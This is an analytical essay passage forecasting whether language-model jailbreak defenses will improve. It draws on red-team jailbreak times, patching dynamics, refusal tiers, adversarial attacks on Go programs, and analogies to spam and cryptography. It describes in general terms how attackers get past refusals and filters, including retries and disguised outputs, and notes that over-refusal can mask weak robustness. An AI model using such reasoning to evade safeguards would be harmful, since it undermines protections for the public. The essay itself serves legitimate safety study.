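Attackers can give a language model any input, and every new ability gives them more to try. This suggests that robustness will plateau, at least for the model's own refusals. Gleave points out that developers do most safety training on short conversations, while the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with length. Longer context windows therefore leave a growing share of possible inputs outside the model's training data.

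Jailbreakers have much less freedom over the output than over the input, because they need to get usable instructions back. A filter that reads the answer may therefore work regardless of how the attacker asked. Azulay and colleagues found that a small text filter flagged most of the harmful answers that one of their image methods produced, and rarely flagged refusals. This advantage has limits too, because an attacker could ask the model to disguise its answers, and one of the impossibility theorems for filters relies on that possibility. Still, output filters are more likely to keep improving than refusal training is.

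### Secret designs and fast patches

Keeping a hosted model's weights secret protects it more than vision researchers would have expected, because images optimized to attack one model seldom work on another. Gleave says that text attacks optimized on open models also transfer less well than they once did, because companies' training methods have diverged. This protection ends if a company's weights leak.

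Updates are the more durable advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues optimized a picture to jailbreak a model partway through its training, then tried it again after more training. The rate of harmful answers fell from about 88% to about 40%, not far above the 30% they got without an attack. Jailbreaks based on meaning can last much longer, so companies have to find and patch them. The old attack on DeepSeek's new model, for example, worked unchanged. Retraining an outside filter costs much less than retraining the main model and is faster.

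Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker who uses one quietly may keep it for a while, but heavy use draws attention and leads to a patch. Suppose an attacker needs E hours to find a jailbreak, can use it for U hours before the company blocks it, and then starts again. The share of the time that the attacker has a working jailbreak is

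$$\frac{U}{U+E}$$

If finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours and the company needs a week to block it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 96% of the time. Blocking it within a day lowers this to 77%. If finding one also takes 80 hours, the figure falls to 23%. A company can therefore improve its protection by reacting faster, even if jailbreaks get no harder to find. This makes continued progress in practice more likely, though frequent changes to the defenses also make progress harder to verify.

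### Repeated attempts and account bans

Unlike length, retries help the attacker. Robust accuracy accounts for them, because a test image counts as a failure if any attempt on it succeeds. A jailbreak test that reports the success rate of single attempts does not, so it makes a chatbot look less vulnerable than an equally weak classifier.

Account bans could remove much of the attacker's advantage, but so far they change the forecast very little. Anthropic has blocked people in China from opening accounts, but according to Gleave, "everyone I know in China has a Claude account." He suggests minimum deposits, which need no technical advance, so bans could help much more within a few years if companies accept a less convenient sign-up.

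### Borderline requests

An image classifier on the leaderboard has to label every image, while a chatbot can refuse to answer. This may be the defender's largest advantage on topics with few legitimate users, where a company can refuse any request that resembles a dangerous one. An attacker then has to change a request a lot before it looks harmless.

Companies also have options between answering and refusing. OpenAI trains its models to give the harmless part of an answer, so someone who asks how to make explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. SecureBio sorts biology questions into tiers, with basic laboratory skills open to anyone, riskier research open to trusted users, and weaponization open to nobody. Chemistry is harder to divide this way because international treaties already name the chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many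 ordinary uses.

The freedom to refuse therefore helps defenders most in biology, less in chemistry and hardly at all in cybersecurity. It also lets a company appear to make progress by refusing more requests, which lowers its jailbreak rate. The resulting loss of usefulness is hard to measure because, as Rando and colleagues complain, no single number captures how useful a chatbot is.

### Commercial incentives

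AI companies have more to lose from a broken defense than the inventors of vision defenses had, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed. They can also pay for far more testing than a university group can. Both are good reasons to expect faster progress than in vision, at least at companies that try to improve their defenses.

The same incentives explain why progress is uneven. Companies started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. A small safety team may leave chemistry for later because it would need experts to help sort the requests. Gleave expects models to be even weaker on harms outside the five domains that FAR.AI tested, because developers have concentrated on those five.

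Weaker companies could catch up quickly with help from stronger ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the main ideas behind their safeguards, and Gleave thinks American companies would lose little by sharing their lists of requests to refuse, but he sees no strong incentive for them to do so. Commercial pressure also works against safeguards wherever refusals drive away paying customers. Cybersecurity has the most such customers, and it is where the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in 2026.

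## Past forecasts of robustness and the choice of comparison

The experts' arguments are mostly about the future, but a few numerical forecasts of robustness can already be compared with results. These forecasts provide a check on how well people predict robustness.

### A contest that included robust accuracy

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four AI benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score anyone would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, as Steinhardt (2023) explains in *AI Forecasting*, were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The others were a video recognition test and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The forecasts and results for June 2022 were:

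| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

The last column uses the same logit scale as the leaderboard comparison. Robust accuracy was the only score that fell short of its forecast, which Steinhardt found somewhat worrying. But the miss was less than a tenth as large as the miss on MATH. The robustness result also fell inside the forecasters' 90% interval, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside theirs. The contest is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated language models in 2021, but only weak evidence that they overestimate robustness.

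The forecasters had also allowed for a slowdown, expecting a rise of 0.18 logits, which would have been slower than the pace up to 2020. Instead, the record stayed at 66.6%, where it had been since 2021.

Progress soon resumed, and the record passed 70.4% in 2023, between six and eighteen months later than forecast. Someone who gave the 2022 result a lot of weight might have ruled out further progress just before it resumed.

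Scoring a forecast on a single date makes the score depend a lot on luck. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts were scored. Had it come out a day later, the best score on that date would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics as well.

The prizes were only about $80 per participant for each benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But better conditions didn't help much. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on uncertainty. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, and it reached that level four years early.

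In his 2023 review, Steinhardt scored only MATH and MMLU. The MATH record had reached 69.6%, while the original contestants had expected 21% by that date and 52% by 2025. Of the forecasters he compared, the public forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself did best, followed by AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong track records), and finally Hypermind. The superforecasters' first-round forecasts had put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, which models passed by mid-2023.

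### Why robustness fell short of its forecast

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, came to a similar ranking three years later. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

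Capability scores and robustness scores respond differently to progress, so people won't necessarily underestimate jailbreak resistance as they underestimated capabilities. The record on MATH can only rise as people find better methods, while robust accuracy falls when someone finds a better attack. Faster AI progress gives defenders better models and attackers better tools, and either side could gain more. In Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests, for example, its newest model resisted every attack by weaker models but not those by a copy of itself.

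Capability can also improve without targeted work, but robustness has needed work of its own. According to Steinhardt, the gains on MMLU up to 2023 came mainly from making language models larger, and nobody had to work on that test in particular. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, recalls that some people once expected models to become smart enough to recognize an attack and refuse. By December 2025 he had seen no evidence that this was the main source of improvement. That informal forecast was too optimistic, much like the one for CIFAR-10.

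But Davies was also pleasantly surprised that a universal jailbreak took his team seven hours. He said he would have been very happy to hear six months earlier that it would take that long. Experts have thus been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about language model safeguards, depending on whether they were thinking about smarter models or about companies adding more defenses.

Capability forecasts sometimes turn out too high as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, forecasters expected 88% and models reached 80.9%. That error, 0.55 logits, is three times as large as the error in the robust accuracy forecast. The largest underestimate was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking competition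 tasks, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. A jailbroken model in 2025 was therefore probably more useful to a hacker than these forecasters had expected, whether or not jailbreaking had become harder.

Listing the possible sources of improvement would suit robustness forecasting better than extrapolating a trend. Steinhardt checked his own reasoning about MATH this way, estimating how much each source might add. Most of the sources he listed turned out to matter, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. A similar list for CIFAR-10 in 2022 would have needed to include better synthetic images, which forecasters could not have inferred from the flat curve.

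### From seven hours to twelve thousand

The UK government called the UK AI Security Institute's rise from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which makes it sound like a rate that might continue. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. If the time kept multiplying by 42 every six months, then after another year it would be

$$7 \times 42^2 = 12{,}348 \text{ hours}$$

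or about six years of full-time work for one person.

Many other curves fit the two measurements equally well. If each six months added the same number of hours, the time after a year would be about 21 hours. If the increase came from a one-time investment, such as adding a set of filters, the time would still be seven hours. The highest of the three predictions is more than 1,700 times the lowest. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

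Later tests don't fit the steepest curve. The Institute still needed only six hours for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and often just hours for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The second of the two original systems came out no later than October 2025, so July 2026 was at least nine months later. By then the curve had already reached

$$7 \times 42^{9/6} \approx 1{,}900 \text{ hours}$$

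The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 tests covered cyberattacks instead of biology, and the testers had privileged access that probably sped them up, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds*.

The choice of topic can determine whether robustness appears to have improved. Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biology but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, a thirtyfold difference that is nearly as large as the whole increase over six months. The six hours for cyberattacks in 2026 is a 36-fold improvement if they also took about 10 minutes in 2025, but no improvement over the seven hours for biology.

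The extrapolation is harder to rule out for biology itself. Anthropic's bounty program for its newest filters ended after an estimated 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak. The data are too limited to support a growth rate for any topic.

In OpenAI's figures for its own models, the trend in robustness depends on the test. Against a fixed set of known prompt injections in search results and other tools, OpenAI reported robustness scores of 0.423 for GPT-5.1, 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But against jailbreaks that adapt over several turns, with the outside safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. On severe biology requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the newer model refused fewer harmless questions.

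A forecaster using only the first series would expect prompt injection to be nearly solved within a few versions. In July 2026, a forecaster using the other series would have predicted a plateau. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers.

### Go-playing programs

With so little data on jailbreaks, a forecast depends heavily on the reference class. Image classifiers are the usual choice, but researchers have also attacked systems that play Go, a board game with exact rules and a clear winner. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that Go should be unusually favorable to the defender. A Go program is designed entirely to resist opponents and trains against them from the start. It can also search through future moves before choosing one.

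Even so, the FAR.AI team trained an attacker that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, a leading Go program. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack also worked against other Go programs, although at first it won only about 3% of those games. A Go player on the team then learned the strategy and, after a few games of trial and error, often beat one of those programs without computer help.

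Search protected KataGo from one attack but not from another. The first attacker won 99% of games when KataGo played without searching, but lost when KataGo considered just 32 positions per move. A later attacker still won 76% of games when KataGo considered 10 million positions per move. Longer reasoning also protected OpenAI's language models more from some attacks than from others.

KataGo's defenders did force attackers to train more. A new attacker won decisively after 0.3% as much training as the original program had received, but needed 6%, twenty times as much, against a hardened version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different type of network. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

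If jailbreaks follow the pattern seen in Go, more capable models will remain easy for a prepared attacker to beat, and each new defense will last until someone trains an attack against it. This comparison suits open-weight models best, because the attackers in Go could play unlimited private games against a fixed copy of KataGo. A company that hosts a chatbot can watch people attack it, change the chatbot and close the attackers' accounts.

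### Spam, software and ciphers

Email providers have those advantages over spammers. Spammers keep changing their messages, and some always get through, but filters keep most spam out of inboxes. People don't expect a perfect spam filter, and email is usable without one.

Spam filters succeed largely because spammers need volume. If an attempt costs c, a success is worth v and the chance of success is p, attacking pays only when

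$$p > \frac{c}{v}$$

Suppose a spam message costs a thousandth of a cent to send and earns a hundredth of a cent, on average, if it gets through. Spamming loses money once filters block more than 90% of messages. But someone who would pay $10,000 for a working jailbreak and spends $1 per attempt has reason to keep trying unless fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The spam comparison therefore predicts that safeguards will work well against cheap, high-volume misuse such as mass-produced scams, but it gives much less reason to expect them to stop a person who needs only one success.

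Ordinary software is a better guide to how language models will fare against determined attackers. Most major operating systems almost certainly still contain flaws that would let an outsider take full control of a computer. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that finding one is now beyond most attackers, while exploiting machine learning systems was often alarmingly easy in 2023. If language models follow the same path, jailbreaks will never end, but the best-defended systems will become too hard for most people to break. The best attackers' success rate could then stay at 100% for decades while the number of people able to break these systems keeps falling.

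Software is the closest of these comparisons because companies can patch hosted chatbots too, but the two are less alike in what a patch achieves. A programmer can often remove the faulty line of code and be sure that flaw is gone. Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic and Google DeepMind researcher who now runs the technical side of a security company, told Kahn that patching the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks closes "those specific attack instances, not the category as a whole."

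Cryptography gives the most hopeful precedent. For most of its history, people who designed ciphers and people who broke them were evenly matched. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, mainly because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study ever since. If jailbreak defenses followed the same path, years of failure would end with a method that nobody could break in practice.

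Cryptographers could win because each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while adding almost no computation for the user. Moving from the old standard's 56-bit keys to 128 bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 2^72, or almost five thousand billion billion. In adversarial training of language models, by contrast, Howe and colleagues found that doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's. Until someone finds a defense that adds as much work for attackers with as little computation as a longer key does, cryptography shows only that a long record of failed defenses doesn't prove a problem unsolvable.

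FAR.AI's essay also considers the possibility that attackers and defenders improve at about the same pace. On this view, systems in 2040 would probably resist attacks from 2020 but could still fall to new ones. The time needed for a jailbreak would stay roughly the same even as both sides became far more sophisticated. Jailbreak times of six or seven hours in both 2025 and 2026 would fit this pattern if the two topics were comparable.

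### What testers and companies expect

People who test or build safeguards have made forecasts about jailbreaks too, though mostly without numbers. In December 2025, Davies said his team had answered each improvement in defenses with more sophisticated attacks. He expected attacks to keep growing more complex wherever attackers were trying hard, and thought the field was "a long way from cracking it".

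In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI also calls it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort to discover them." When it launched the model, it said people would find new ways around its existing safeguards, according to Kahn. A company has a motive to lower expectations, because it is then less embarrassing when someone breaks its product. Still, OpenAI's testers and its critics expect the same thing, and the company is aiming for the outcome that the software comparison predicts.

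How quickly attackers and defenders work may matter as much as how hard a model is to jailbreak. A vice president at the security company Darktrace told Kahn that she worried less about one jailbroken model than about attackers finding flaws faster while defenders still rely on people to decide what to fix. If she is right, a jailbreak could do more damage even if it takes as long to find as before, because the attacker has longer to use it.

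The 2023 FAR.AI essay argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should think a solution within a decade unlikely, because progress over the previous ten years had been limited. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remained. The essay also predicted that much more money would be spent on defenses once valuable products depended on them. That has begun to happen, and Gleave has since become more optimistic.

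None of these statements would be easy to score. "New jailbreaks will appear" will almost certainly come true whether progress is rapid or absent. A forecast that could be proven wrong would specify the topic, the testers' access, what counts as a universal jailbreak, and a date. For instance, someone might give a 60% chance that outside experts with ordinary customer access will need more than 100 hours to find a universal biology jailbreak for the best-defended chatbot released in 2027. Steinhardt's contestants had to be that specific, which is why their small error on robust accuracy is still informative.
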